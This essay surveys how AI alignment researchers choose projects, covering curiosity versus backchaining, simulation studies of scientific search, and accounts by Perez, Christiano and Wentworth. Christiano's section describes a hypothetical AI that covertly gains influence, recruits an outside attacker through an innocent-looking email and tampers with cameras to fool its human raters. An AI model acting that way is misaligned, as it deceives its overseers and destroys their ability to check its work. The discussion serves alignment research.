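MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) is the last in a series of posts on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Simple theories of rational choice treat the agent as outside its world, but a real AI system runs on a computer inside it. The series follows an imaginary embedded agent called Emmy, and the narrator admits not understanding how she weighs her options or models herself.

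MIRI's worry behind these puzzles is that people have the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is, because those concepts stop working once the agent is part of the world. It mostly doesn't try to match each puzzle to a way that AI could go wrong, and isn't predicting that a future system will cause trouble by being "too Bayesian". Developers who build powerful systems with the wrong concepts will be badly placed to understand those systems. They are also unlikely to correct the concepts just by making AI more capable, since brute-force search can produce capable systems that nobody understands, as evolution did with human brains.

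Anyone who insisted on linking these puzzles directly to a particular disaster would have to make up the link. MIRI sees this danger in judging research only by its practical impact, because people who want something solid early on are tempted to use whatever premises they have. Curiosity instead leads people to whatever confuses them and encourages them to recheck their assumptions.

In the imaginary project on test recognition, the researcher working backward assumes that the model recognises tests, and may grow less willing to doubt this as they write more questions. The curious researcher, who only wants to know which words change the answer, might find that the model is reacting to one stiff phrase the question-writer happened to use, in which case the questions don't measure test recognition.

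But curiosity doesn't always lead people back to their premises, and someone can spend years fascinated by puzzles inside a mistaken framework. Writing out the steps is also meant to expose weak premises, and it can if the researcher keeps returning to the step they trust least, rather than writing the chain once to get started and never looking at it again.

MIRI recommends curiosity only "at times", alongside practical thinking, and says that curiosity isn't the ultimate reason for choosing these problems. That reason is a theory of impact in which better concepts help developers understand their systems and be justifiably confident in how they will behave. The theory has few specific steps, so it is hard to check, and the obvious doubt is whether the concepts would be developed in time.

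*The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes this as one of two opposite mistakes. Research can be too abstract for its findings to connect with practice in time, or too concrete for them to carry over to AGI in time. Some people will judge a project too abstract and others will judge the same project too concrete, because the answer depends on what they expect from AI. A researcher therefore can't settle the question by following curiosity.

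### Discoveries that nobody could have planned

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would now choose problems that were on the critical path to a good outcome and that it was especially well placed to work on. Ngo replied that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity.

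He also made a version of the claim that he called provocative, that for the most important breakthroughs it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance". He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had their theories, how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter recalled a similar remark by the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, who couldn't see how writing the philosopher David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* would have scored highly by effective altruism's methods.

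These examples count against a strict rule that nobody should start a project without naming its use, because the rule would have excluded some of the most valuable work in history. They are much weaker evidence that curiosity is the better way to choose, because they leave out the curiosity that led nowhere, including Newton's own years of work on alchemy. Suppose 10,000 people follow their curiosity and one in 1,000 makes a great discovery, while 1,000 people work backward from a goal and one in 200 does. Historians would find ten great discoveries from curiosity and five from planning, although the planners were five times as likely to succeed.

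Alignment researchers also differ from Newton and Darwin in needing their work to have one particular effect, perhaps within a few years. If nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery, researchers can't predict that it will make AI safer.

Galileo seems a better example at first. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a response to the DeepMind team, tells how he heard of the Dutch spyglass in 1609, when Venetian glassmakers were already making spectacle lenses. He raised its magnification from three times to twenty and showed ships fifty miles away to the Venetian senators, who doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

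A reader objected that Galileo did this because he had long struggled with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, and edited the post to say more about the debate over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The story now supports a narrower lesson, since Galileo was curious about a question he already thought important and used an instrument that other people had developed to sell. Another reader added that Galileo was curious because the telescope offered a definite answer where people could previously only speculate, which is close to Hamming's "reasonable attack".

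Another of Ngo's examples, from *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, has a similar limit. He suggested that effective altruists' promotion of bednets might come to look like a major distraction from malaria vaccines and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, though he said he didn't know much about the details. But anyone developing a malaria vaccine can explain in a sentence how it would save lives. The example supports ambitious science over small improvements, and someone who worked backward from ending malaria could have made the same case.

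The best argument for Ngo's claim rests on how science advances rather than on a count of geniuses. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he thinks the field's biggest mistake was failing to see that science advances through new concepts, which link together into a new way of describing the subject. People can only write a chain of steps in the concepts they already have, so if the crucial step is a new concept, they can't include it. They could still write "find better concepts" as a step, as MIRI more or less does, but that does little to help them choose a project.

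The DeepMind team accepted that undirected science might produce the largest breakthroughs and wanted some of the field to pursue it. But the team also expected too many people to choose such work because they find it appealing. It therefore saw the disagreement as partly about how many researchers should take each approach.

### Small advances and dangerous curiosity

In the same comment, Ngo also criticised much of the field for a "marginalist" mindset. His examples included evaluations, forecasts, alarming demonstrations, safety cases and a Californian AI bill. He wrote that most of the field seemed to be aiming for a really persuasive memo to politicians, and that everyone seemed to have given up. He later clarified that this criticism wasn't mainly about the DeepMind team. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose future scenarios were among the examples, was surprised because he saw his plans as ambitious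 attempts to solve nearly all the problems.

Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginalist approaches, so anyone who thinks such an approach could work should generally prefer it. Ngo conceded that the word "marginalist" had mixed up work whose effects are mainly political with engineering that makes models better aligned. He wanted more science, meaning work that might explain something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. Shah then made the same claim about engineering, but pointed out that engineering in this sense includes much of what universities call science. The examples of Newton and Darwin therefore can't show that science is better than engineering until somebody decides which ordinary research counts as science and which as engineering.

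Ngo also clarified that he doesn't believe everyone will die unless people understand intelligence deeply, and he puts the chance of doom below 50 percent. He thinks people's contributions are reliably good only if they are attempting something principled. In his view, agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are about the only parts of AI safety that meet this standard. He can't tell whether evaluations, training on human ratings and most governance work are good, bad or neutral.

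Shah answered that almost any action might do harm, even a donation to an anti-malaria charity. He would accept at least a 10 percent chance that any given part of the field makes things worse, but still expects its work to lower the risk substantially overall.

He also found it odd to combine moderate odds of doom with doubts about small advances. In complicated situations, he thinks, the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

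chance of success = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here x stands for everything that affects the outcome, such as the quality of the methods and the care people take. If the chance of success is 50 percent, raising x by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points. If the chance is 2 percent, the same improvement adds about 0.2 points. Small advances should therefore matter most to people who think the chance of success is close to 50 percent.

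This assumes that people can tell which projects raise x and which lower it. Shah named the case where they can't as a possible exception, and wondered whether Ngo believed they can't. Ngo's remarks about evaluations and governance suggest that he does, at least for those fields. So the two seem to disagree mainly about whether researchers can recognise a small improvement, and the history of great discoveries can't settle that.

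Wei Dai raised a different objection, that even AI safety researchers who follow their curiosity might do harm by solving the wrong problems. He would hesitate to encourage them to do so. He agreed that curiosity often drives important discoveries and had driven much of his own work, but he thought it had also been the main cause of AI progress until perhaps the last few years, when money and power became more important. He believed his own curiosity had led him to unusually good problems, through luck or some skill he couldn't explain, but that his early interest in cryptocurrency might still have done more harm than good. He thought the world was too complicated, and changed too fast, for intuition to find good strategies consistently.

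Ngo replied that in the first decades of AI, researchers really were trying to understand thinking. He said they set this aside for results that were easier to measure when they turned to deep learning, which trains large neural networks. He admitted that such explanations are easy to invent afterwards and proposed a check. If he is right, researchers should have avoided deep learning partly because they thought it didn't explain thinking. He suspected this was true but hadn't looked it up.

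Leo Gao's account of specialists who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers gives this some support, but it helps only half of Ngo's case. If people who wanted to understand language and vision avoided the method that worked, then curiosity is less to blame for the danger, but it was also a poor guide to what would succeed. People thinking about impact may also have contributed to the danger, as Ngo argued in *What just happened?*.

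Ngo asked Wei Dai for cases where careful strategic reasoning had made the world better. Wei Dai said good examples were hard to think of because people are so bad at this kind of reasoning, but those he offered included the theory of nuclear deterrence, the influence of economics on government policy, and MIRI's changes of strategy. Ngo found economics the most convincing. He wasn't sure that game theory had made nuclear war less likely, since John von Neumann, one of its founders, was very aggressive, and deterrence may have given governments an excuse to stockpile weapons.

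Ngo also argued that if people are bad at this kind of reasoning, they should rely on it less. Wei Dai thought other ways of deciding had worked better when the world changed slowly and people had time to learn from their mistakes. Neither had a systematic record to draw on. Ngo said he should write up the equivalent case for virtues, and perhaps for science.

### Sharing the same mistake

tsvibt's dialogue also contains an argument about the field as a whole. People's interests differ, so someone who follows theirs will probably think about things that nobody else is thinking about.

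The value of pursuing several projects depends on how much they have in common. Projects that share a premise tend to fail together, as do several routes to an effect that all depend on the same company. If every project needs a premise that has a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 20 percent, however many there are.

*Returning to ARC* gives a possible example. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory.) Some researchers try to monitor AI systems or keep them from taking over, and others try to change training so that it doesn't reward a takeover. Even optimists usually expect these methods to break down once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, but the breaking points seem highly correlated, and all the methods might fail before AI becomes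 broadly superhuman.

Curiosity would only broaden research if researchers were curious about different things. The reader who complained about physics and mathematics had noticed that tsvibt's examples came from a narrow range, and people with similar educations may be drawn to the same puzzles. One critic of interpretability thought it had dominated for years because the community worships geniuses, but many readers disagreed.

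Shared stories can also spread because people don't do enough backward reasoning of their own. Someone who has talked informally and individually with roughly 75 fellows on AI safety and governance programmes, mostly governance fellows, has the impression that a large fraction couldn't explain from scratch why AI is dangerous. Possible reasons are that the programmes last only 8 to 12 weeks, many mentors want help with their own agendas, and admitting confusion is embarrassing. The suggested exercise is to write a threat model on a blank page without looking anything up, and to notice where one gets stuck.

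That exercise is backchaining, or close to it. A hundred people who did it independently would probably produce more varied projects than a hundred who took their theory of impact from the same mentor. The objection about shared mistakes therefore applies mainly to borrowing someone else's theory.

### Advice on the core problems

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), tsvibt is much more critical of new ideas than in the dialogue. The advice is for people who want to figure out how to design an AGI that does what humans would want. tsvibt doesn't especially recommend trying this, and thinks stopping capabilities research matters more and increasing human intelligence would be a better investment.

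Those who try anyway should assume that they already rely on other people's answers to many important questions. They should find out which answers these are and start to doubt them. Questioning the easiest assumption, for example by asking "what even is alignment?", can be a way to avoid learning from people who have thought about the problem for longer. Researchers also have to doubt their own ideas until they understand the fundamental reason each one can't work. They should notice when they want an idea to be good because it would bring them collaborators or funding.

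In tsvibt's advice, people alternate between "babble", producing ideas freely, and "prune", cutting them down, and each round of pruning should improve the next round of ideas. This differs from the constant testing that the dialogue warns against because the two activities happen at separate times. The advice also explicitly makes an exception for fragile early ideas, which people shouldn't crush.

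The pruning should start with complete proposals for a safe and useful AGI. A beginner might break five of them, do something else for a while, then invent one or two and break those too. People who work only on components never learn to spot what tsvibt calls shell games, proposals in which each part looks solved because the difficulty has moved to another part. Soares made a similar objection to training a second system to report what the main AI knows.

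When a proposal fails, researchers should draw a broad conclusion, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute it. They should also ask big questions early, because a mistaken assumption closes off an area of research for as long as researchers hold it. This approach works backward from the outcome, since it starts with whole proposals and asks what any solution would need. It is meant to widen the search, because each failure can overturn the framework as well as the project.

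tsvibt expects ordinary science to be too slow, and compares alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. Most current alignment research is like drawing better pictures of the moon with the naked eye. Agent foundations is like mathematicians playing around, which would eventually lead to calculus and help with calculating trajectories, but only after a very long time. What the task needs is some other approach that nobody has found yet. By this comparison, even research driven by curiosity about the right subject may arrive too late.

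tsvibt describes the advice as quickly written and gives no evidence for it beyond about a decade of work on the problem and some mentoring, whose success is unknown. One practical suggestion could be tested. About ten people have heard from tsvibt that they should take an ordinary job, spend five hours a week on alignment research from scratch, write about it, and do more if they make progress. tsvibt doesn't know whether this has worked for anyone, and guesses that people tend to adopt the opinions of their employer or run out of energy for original work. A more expensive alternative is to pay newcomers for one to four years of independent investigation, which would also show how many of them find nothing.

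## What formal models and computer experiments show

It would take years to find out how many newcomers discover nothing when they are paid to investigate freely. A computer can run a much simpler search hundreds of times, with and without a goal, and count the failures. The best-known experiment of this kind used simulated robots in a maze, and its results seem to support the view that nobody can plan a major discovery.

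### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by repeatedly copying the highest-scoring ones with small random changes. Each candidate was a neural network that steered a robot through a maze for a fixed time. Goal-directed search scored a network higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. Novelty search scored it higher the farther its robot finished from where other robots had finished.

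To measure novelty, the program kept an archive of finishing points that had been unusual when they first occurred. It compared each new finishing point with the k nearest ones in the archive and the current population:

novelty = (sum of the distances to the k nearest finishing points) / k

If k is 3 and those distances are 2, 3 and 4, the novelty is 3. A robot that finishes in a crowded corner scores close to zero. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to decide when to stop the search. As a further comparison, Lehman and Stanley assigned scores at random.

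| Maze | Goal-directed search | Novelty search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

Even in the medium maze, goal-directed search took about three times as many attempts as novelty search. In the hard maze, it did no better than scoring robots at random, because the maze has dead ends close to the goal. A robot that drives into one gets a high score, and any small change that takes it back out lowers the score. The successful route initially leads away from the goal, so the algorithm keeps discarding robots that start along it. Under novelty search, many robots soon finish in the dead end, so those that finish elsewhere score higher.

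Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, which loosens when the fingers are pushed together, not when they are pulled apart. They found a smaller advantage for novelty with a simulated two-legged robot, which walked 4.0 metres on average when controlled by networks from novelty search and 2.9 metres when controlled by networks rewarded for distance. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall as far forward as possible. Novelty search also favours falling at first, but once the robots run out of new ways to fall, they have to stay upright to do anything new.

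### When novelty does badly

Removing two of the maze's outer walls made novelty search fail, because a robot could wander into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Goal-directed search did just as badly there, so the failure of one method isn't a reason to expect the other to work.

Novelty search also depends on what the programmer counts as new. In the maze this was the robot's finishing point, which has to change for the robot to reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only the distance from the goal, two robots on opposite sides of the maze could count as identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. A researcher who wants to do something new has a similar choice, since a project can be new in its method, its question or merely its vocabulary.

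Later methods combine novelty with quality. One adds the two scores, with a chosen weight on each. Another rewards novelty only in candidates that meet a minimum standard, which can rise during the search. Lehman and Stanley report a maze experiment in which searching for novelty alone reached the goal fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal gave more exact solutions. They suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and a goal to improve it.

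*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested a related method that rewards robots for departing from the trend of earlier generations. In the paper's most deceptive maze, this method succeeded in 67 of 100 runs, novelty search in 48 and goal-directed search in none. The advantage over goal-directed search therefore holds in more than one maze, but all these mazes are deceptive by design.

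### What the robots have in common with researchers

The goal-directed search in these experiments favored whatever seemed closer to the goal, with no map or planned route. It behaved like a researcher who always picks the project that will most improve this month's score on a safety benchmark. Backchaining is different. Someone with a map of the maze could start at the goal and trace the route back to the entrance, including the parts that lead away from the goal. The experiments are therefore good evidence against judging projects by how close they seem to the goal, but much weaker evidence against reasoning backward from it.

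However, backchaining only helps if the researcher can work out the intermediate steps. Programmers sometimes guide a search through a series of easier goals. Lehman and Stanley point out that this requires knowing the steps in advance, which may be impossible for an ambitious goal. Ngo makes a similar point about steps that need a concept nobody has yet.

The robots also had far more attempts than any researcher gets. When novelty search solved the hard maze, it took about 35,000 attempts on average. A researcher who completes a project every three months for forty years gets 160. The program could also detect immediately when a robot had reached the goal, whereas an alignment researcher may never find out whether a project achieved its goal.

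Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better", but they end with a stronger message: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." Their results support this when each attempt takes few resources, many attempts are possible, the search space is bounded, and the measure of progress is deceptive. Alignment research may well have deceptive measures of progress, but each attempt takes substantial resources and researchers can't make many.

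### Finding out early that a project will fail

With only 160 attempts, a researcher can't spend long on the ones that fail. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends starting with the steps that give the most information per unit of time. He used to start with the easiest step, and often found that the whole plan was impossible when he reached the hard one.

Suppose a project has two steps of one month each, with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Both must succeed, and the researcher stops if the first one they try fails. The average time spent is:

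- safer step first: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 months
- riskier step first: 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 months

The chance of finishing a project is 27 percent whichever steps come first. But someone who works through similar projects until one succeeds will need about 7.0 months on average if they start with the safer steps, and about 4.8 if they start with the riskier ones.

If the steps take different amounts of time, Steinhardt compares their failure rates:

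failure rate = ln(1 / probability of success) / time

In one of his examples, an easy step takes half an hour and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40 percent of the time. The failure rates are about 0.21 and 0.23 per hour, so the hard step should narrowly come first. This assumes that a failure can appear at any moment. If failures appear only at the end of a step, the easy one should come first because it takes so little time.

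It is better still to do a quick check on every risky step before completing any of them. Steinhardt's example is a large dataset that takes a long time to set up. Downloading a few thousand examples and reading some by hand may show that it is unsuitable. In the imaginary project on test recognition, the researcher could spend an afternoon checking whether small changes in wording reverse the model's answers before writing two hundred questions.

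Steinhardt's evidence is his own experience. After making little progress for over a year, he finished about one project every four months, though he had made other changes too. He admits that he invented the probabilities in his examples and that nobody can estimate them so precisely in practice, but the basic argument requires only a rough idea of which step is more likely to fail.

This need not conflict with the advice not to test new ideas too soon. Steinhardt thinks a failed experiment may rule out only 0.1 percent of the ways to carry out an idea, so he looks for the reason it failed before giving up on the idea. He also argues that quick tests let people try more ideas that are unlikely to work, since each failure takes less time.

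The rule works well with backchaining, because a written chain of steps gives the researcher a list of things to check. Before spending months on a test, the would-be evaluator can ask whether the company has ever delayed a release. But nobody can check whether a method will work on AI systems that don't exist yet, so a researcher who only looked for early failures might test every step except the one most likely to fail.

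### Exploring and exploiting

Even a project that is going well may be worth leaving for a better one. The explore-exploit trade-off is the choice between using the best option known so far and spending time learning about others.

Suppose a researcher's current method yields one useful result a month. A new method has a 20 percent chance of yielding three a month and otherwise yields nothing, and testing it takes a month that yields no results. With n months left, staying with the current method yields n results. Trying the new one yields 1.4 × (n − 1) on average, because the researcher then keeps whichever method is better and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Trying the new method is therefore better with twelve months left (15.4 results to 12) but slightly worse with three (2.8 to 3). So people who expect dangerous AI soon have less reason to try new methods for the sake of their own results.

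The answer changes if other people can use what the researcher learns. Suppose ten people have three months left, and one of them tries the new method and tells the others. The tester can expect 2.8 results instead of 3, but the group can expect 37 instead of 30. A project may therefore be best for the field but a poor choice for the researcher who does it.

Real laboratories face this choice too. *Exploit or Explore* studied structural biology laboratories, which work out the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. In simulations where these laboratories didn't explore, their output and citations fell substantially. But the laboratories could tell whether they had found a structure, and they explored partly to learn where to put their resources, which is closer to forward-chaining than to following a puzzle for its own sake.

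### Simulated communities of scientists

Philosophers of science have built models to study which mix of people makes the most progress. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, represent a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is one approach, meaning a particular combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory, and similar approaches are next to each other. The height of a square is the importance of what the approach would reveal. Two hills rise from a worthless plain, where the simulated scientists start. They move one square at a time by one of three rules:

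- Controls climb when they can and ignore everyone else.
- Followers prefer the best neighbouring square that someone has already visited.
- Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited.

In the original results, ten mavericks nearly always found both hilltops, taking 80 rounds on average. Ten controls took about 6,000 rounds when they succeeded, and ten followers never found both. Adding a few mavericks also seemed to make followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon thought that being a maverick probably demands more than being a follower, so the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

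*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports that simulated scientists who wandered the plain at random found both hilltops about 24 times faster than the controls. Because of mistakes in the original code, controls on the plain stood still 98 percent of the time, and a follower with nobody nearby stepped back and forth between two squares forever.

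After the mistakes were corrected, ten controls found both hilltops in every run, while ten mavericks did so in only 75 percent of runs. The mavericks' effect on followers also disappeared. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the valuable squares on their own and 21 percent with fifty mavericks among them. The mixed group did better only because of what the mavericks themselves found.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected to the assumptions instead, arguing that scientists have little reason to repeat a neighbour's work exactly and can usually learn about work some distance from their own. In her model, "explorers" look for untouched squares far from other people's work, and "extractors" look for untouched squares close to the best discovery they know about.

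When people could see and move only one square, all-explorer groups did best for most of the search. Once they could see and move at least three squares, mixed groups did best, because extractors could notice a promising discovery and get to it. Mixing also made progress more predictable. At a range of ten squares, the results of all-extractor groups varied about four times as much as those of groups with 40 percent explorers. But when people could move anywhere, progress slowed again, apparently because extractors crowded onto the higher hill and neglected the other.

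At a range of ten, each extractor found more than four times as much value as each explorer. Thoma suggests that explorers need another reason to explore, such as grants, prestige or the thrill of doing something new.

Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes, where the value of one belief or technique depends on many others. Copying a colleague's successful change didn't help when those values were random, but groups that copied made progress roughly two to five times as fast when similar combinations tended to have similar values. Nobody knows which of these landscapes a real field resembles, so it is hard to say whether its members should copy one another more or less.

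### Keeping several approaches alive for a while

Copying can also make a whole field give up on a good idea after one unlucky result. Suppose a new treatment cures 60 percent of patients and the old one cures 50 percent. A trial of the new treatment on ten patients has a 17 percent chance of curing fewer than half. If every hospital hears of that result and goes back to the old treatment, nobody will discover the mistake. If five hospitals each run their own trial before hearing from the others, the chance that all five get such a bad result is about 1 in 8,000.

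The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a more general model of this problem and found that a community can keep testing several options if its members hear less about each other's results, or if they start with extreme beliefs that take a lot of evidence to change. If both conditions hold, the members never come to agree on the truth. So he recommends temporary diversity, in which a community keeps several approaches long enough to test them fairly and then converges on the best one.

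*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that hearing less from colleagues helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little evidence at a time, and the right theory is only slightly more successful than the wrong one. In easier cases, it slows everyone down. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) similarly found that mixing different ways of learning helps only when the problems are difficult enough. Alignment seems to be a hard case, but these models assume that scientists can get evidence about which approach is better, and alignment researchers often can't.

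Groups can also preserve a variety of approaches while their members communicate freely. Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, simulated groups of 100 scientists searching a rugged landscape with over a million possible solutions. The scientists alternated between making small changes to their own solution and copying from colleagues. In some groups everyone copied the best solution they knew of, and in others they copied any colleague who was doing better than they were. The groups that copied any better colleague improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions, because their members had tried more alternatives before they agreed. This result was less reliable when the scientists copied in every round, which left too little time to develop each solution.

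In a mixed group, those who copied the best solution did better early on and still benefited later from their colleagues' exploration. Wu's results therefore raise the same problem as Thoma's, since the people who help the group most have a reason to stop exploring.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things known to improve group decisions do so by widening the range of solutions people consider or by slowing the spread of the early favourite. Examples include people's reluctance to change their minds, errors in communication and sparse social networks.

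### Choosing for a field and choosing for oneself

A funder can use these models to justify paying for some projects that look worse than the current favourite. An individual can't draw the same conclusion without looking at what other people are doing. If hundreds of people already work on one approach, a less promising alternative may be more useful, but if the field is already scattered, more people may need to follow up the best result so far.

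None of the models shows that the variety has to come from curiosity. In Wu's best group, everyone followed the same rule. Alexander and colleagues also got good results from groups whose members all kept their distance from one another. Ten researchers who backchain from ten different threat models could supply as much variety as ten who follow their curiosity.

Success is also easier to recognise in the models than in alignment. Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists learn the exact value of an approach by visiting it once. Alexander and colleagues point out that if visitors sometimes misjudged what they found, mavericks might do badly, because they would avoid good approaches that someone had wrongly dismissed. Failure in alignment is often hidden, so some people should probably go back to abandoned approaches, which neither a maverick nor a follower would do.

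The models also don't show how many people should explore, because that depends on the shape of the landscape and how far people can see. Thoma's results suggest that exploration is worth more when others can build on it. A curious researcher who never writes up what they find, or whose colleagues can't get funding to change direction, is like an explorer in her one-square model, where extractors rarely manage to follow explorers.

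## How individual researchers say they choose

Unlike simulated scientists, which follow a programmed rule, real researchers can describe the choices they faced and their reasons. Most of these accounts come from successful people looking back. Hindsight distorts an account less when researchers write down a plan before they know the result or describe a failure within weeks, as a few alignment researchers have done.

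### A day of experiments and a shared document

Perez gives one of the most detailed accounts in *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview from April 2024. He describes two ways of choosing projects, top-down and bottom-up, which correspond to backchaining and forward-chaining.

The imaginary project on test recognition resembles one of Perez's. He knew that other researchers cared whether models can tell training and testing from ordinary use. He thought of something to ask a model, tried it, and got an interesting answer, without first ranking the topic against others or spending half a day reading about it.

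After about a day of experiments like this, he writes up the results and why he thinks they matter. He sends this to people inside and outside Anthropic, and their comments help him decide whether to continue. He works out the theory of change during the project. If the direction turns out to be unimportant, he may have lost only a couple of hours. He also finds that early results improve the discussion, because the value of such a project depends on details that nobody can judge in the abstract.

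One of his interviewers, Mikita Balesni of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, suggested that Perez chooses topics top-down and methods bottom-up. This fits his work on adversarial robustness, which tries to make models resist deliberate attempts to misuse them. He chose the topic because of the danger, then used experiments to help him decide between training the model to resist, monitoring it during use, and examining its internals. It fits his work on test recognition less well, since that topic wasn't at the top of any list. Perez couldn't say whether he worked top-down or bottom-up more often.

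He says he favours working bottom-up when a clearly more capable model appears, or when models gain a new ability such as handling images, because there are then many easy discoveries that nobody has looked for. Around the time of GPT-3, when few alignment researchers worked on language models, he spent a day or two checking whether a model could learn from written feedback. The result encouraged him to develop a training method based on such feedback.

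He leans toward working top-down when a problem has a deadline. In 2024, he expected that people would soon be able to do serious harm by getting past a model's safeguards, so he thought robustness had to come before problems that could wait.

Perez is wary of any project in which an experiment takes more than a day, because he can't run it overnight and see the result in the morning. He considers a month of preparation before the first experiment worse, although he thinks training models on human ratings may have justified a lot of initial work. He often finds such problems by circulating a two-page plan. The most useful comment he gets is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it succeeded completely, so his readers do some of the reasoning backward from impact.

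He also warns about projects that make some progress, but too slowly. Continuing such a project always seems useful, so he compares it with his best alternative. He once spent about a fifth of his time on a side project in which contractors wrote test questions for models, and each round took about a week. Over one weekend, he got language models to write the questions instead, which worked so well that he made it his main project. When asked about the turning point, he said he remembered only a strong sense that the task should be easier, so his account is better evidence of how quickly he switched than of what gave him the idea.

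### Who should copy this approach

Perez thinks a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for junior researchers, unless a mentor gives them a good direction or checks the one they have. He has had similar help from his colleagues at Anthropic, who tend to be drawn to interesting problems. But he also thinks the approach is underrated, and that many newcomers spend a month or more reading criticisms of every idea when they could try one in an hour. Both pieces of advice make sense for newcomers with a mentor, but those without one still need another way to choose a topic.

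One commenter wouldn't recommend that anybody choose projects by starting from what is quick and paying attention to what other people discuss. The commenter thinks this will reliably produce papers with almost no counterfactual impact, because somebody else would probably have done similar work.

Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He acknowledged that the approach is controversial on the Alignment Forum, though less so among machine-learning researchers. He likes it partly because he thinks some existing research agendas are promising and neglected, so a fast worker might double the amount of good work on one. He thinks it is the wrong approach for anyone who finds the existing agendas unpromising or believes they already get too much attention.

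Perez and his critic disagree partly about whether the field lacks ideas more than it lacks people to carry them out. The number of papers Perez's method produces can't settle this, because the critic also expects it to produce papers.

### Looking for the story in which a proposal fails

Paul Christiano is the theorist mentioned earlier who tests proposed training methods by telling failure stories. He described this way of working in 2021.

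In one of his examples, an AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after each action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI chooses plans whose videos should get high ratings.

In the failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the people rating the videos. It finds a plan to gain influence in ways they can't see, perhaps through a harmless-looking email that gets help from an outside attacker, and then use that influence to make the cameras show a pleasant fiction. The AI chooses this plan because the fiction looks better than any future it could actually bring about.

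Christiano doesn't know whether this would happen, but he can't rule it out, so he looks for a better method. He might give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. His next failure story then involves activity that cameras don't show, such as the programs a computer is running. The AI may know about this activity in a form the assistants can't extract, so the tampering stays hidden.

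He gives several reasons for working this way. Thinking of one failure is often quicker than finding out how a method behaves in practice. He can use simple, extreme cases, because the method is supposed to work in those too. If he can't think of a story in which a method fails, it also has a good chance of working on future AI systems, whatever they look like. If he finds no such method, the stories may together explain what makes alignment hard, which he would also count as a success.

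Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. He based this largely on intuition and named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns. He also thought there might be a 50 percent chance that theory would produce no major insight and only experiments would matter, so he wanted people to work on theory and experiments at the same time.

His stopping rule is less exact than it sounds, because someone has to judge which stories are plausible. A reviewer who greatly admired the method called this a judgement call, and wasn't sure that adding AI assistants was the right response to the first failure. Someone who rejects that step might follow the same method and spend years on quite different proposals.

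### A plan revised in public

John Wentworth's plan runs over many years, whereas Christiano can reject a proposal in an afternoon. Wentworth, who argued that easy problems crowd out important ones, published *The Plan* in 2021 and has revised it every year since. The first step was to clear up basic confusions about what an agent is, and the second was to build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although his median estimate was that AGI would arrive in only 10 to 15 years.

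Wentworth reasoned backward from the goal of aligning AI. He argued that developers can't improve alignment by trial and error until they can recognise an improvement, which requires knowing what agents and values are. To know that, they need a reliable way to identify high-level things, such as trees or goals, in a physical system or a trained model. He therefore worked on natural abstractions, the concepts that different minds tend to share.

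| Year | Change to the plan or its prospects | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Human values became one possible target among several | Theory went faster than expected, but planned algorithms for simulated environments didn't work out |
| 2023 | The plan became one example among many possible routes | New mathematics handled approximate cases |
| 2024 | He put the chance of a good outcome below 50 percent | Three to four months on an image editor taught him little |
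| 2025 | Little change | He was looking for the next "foothold" in the theory |

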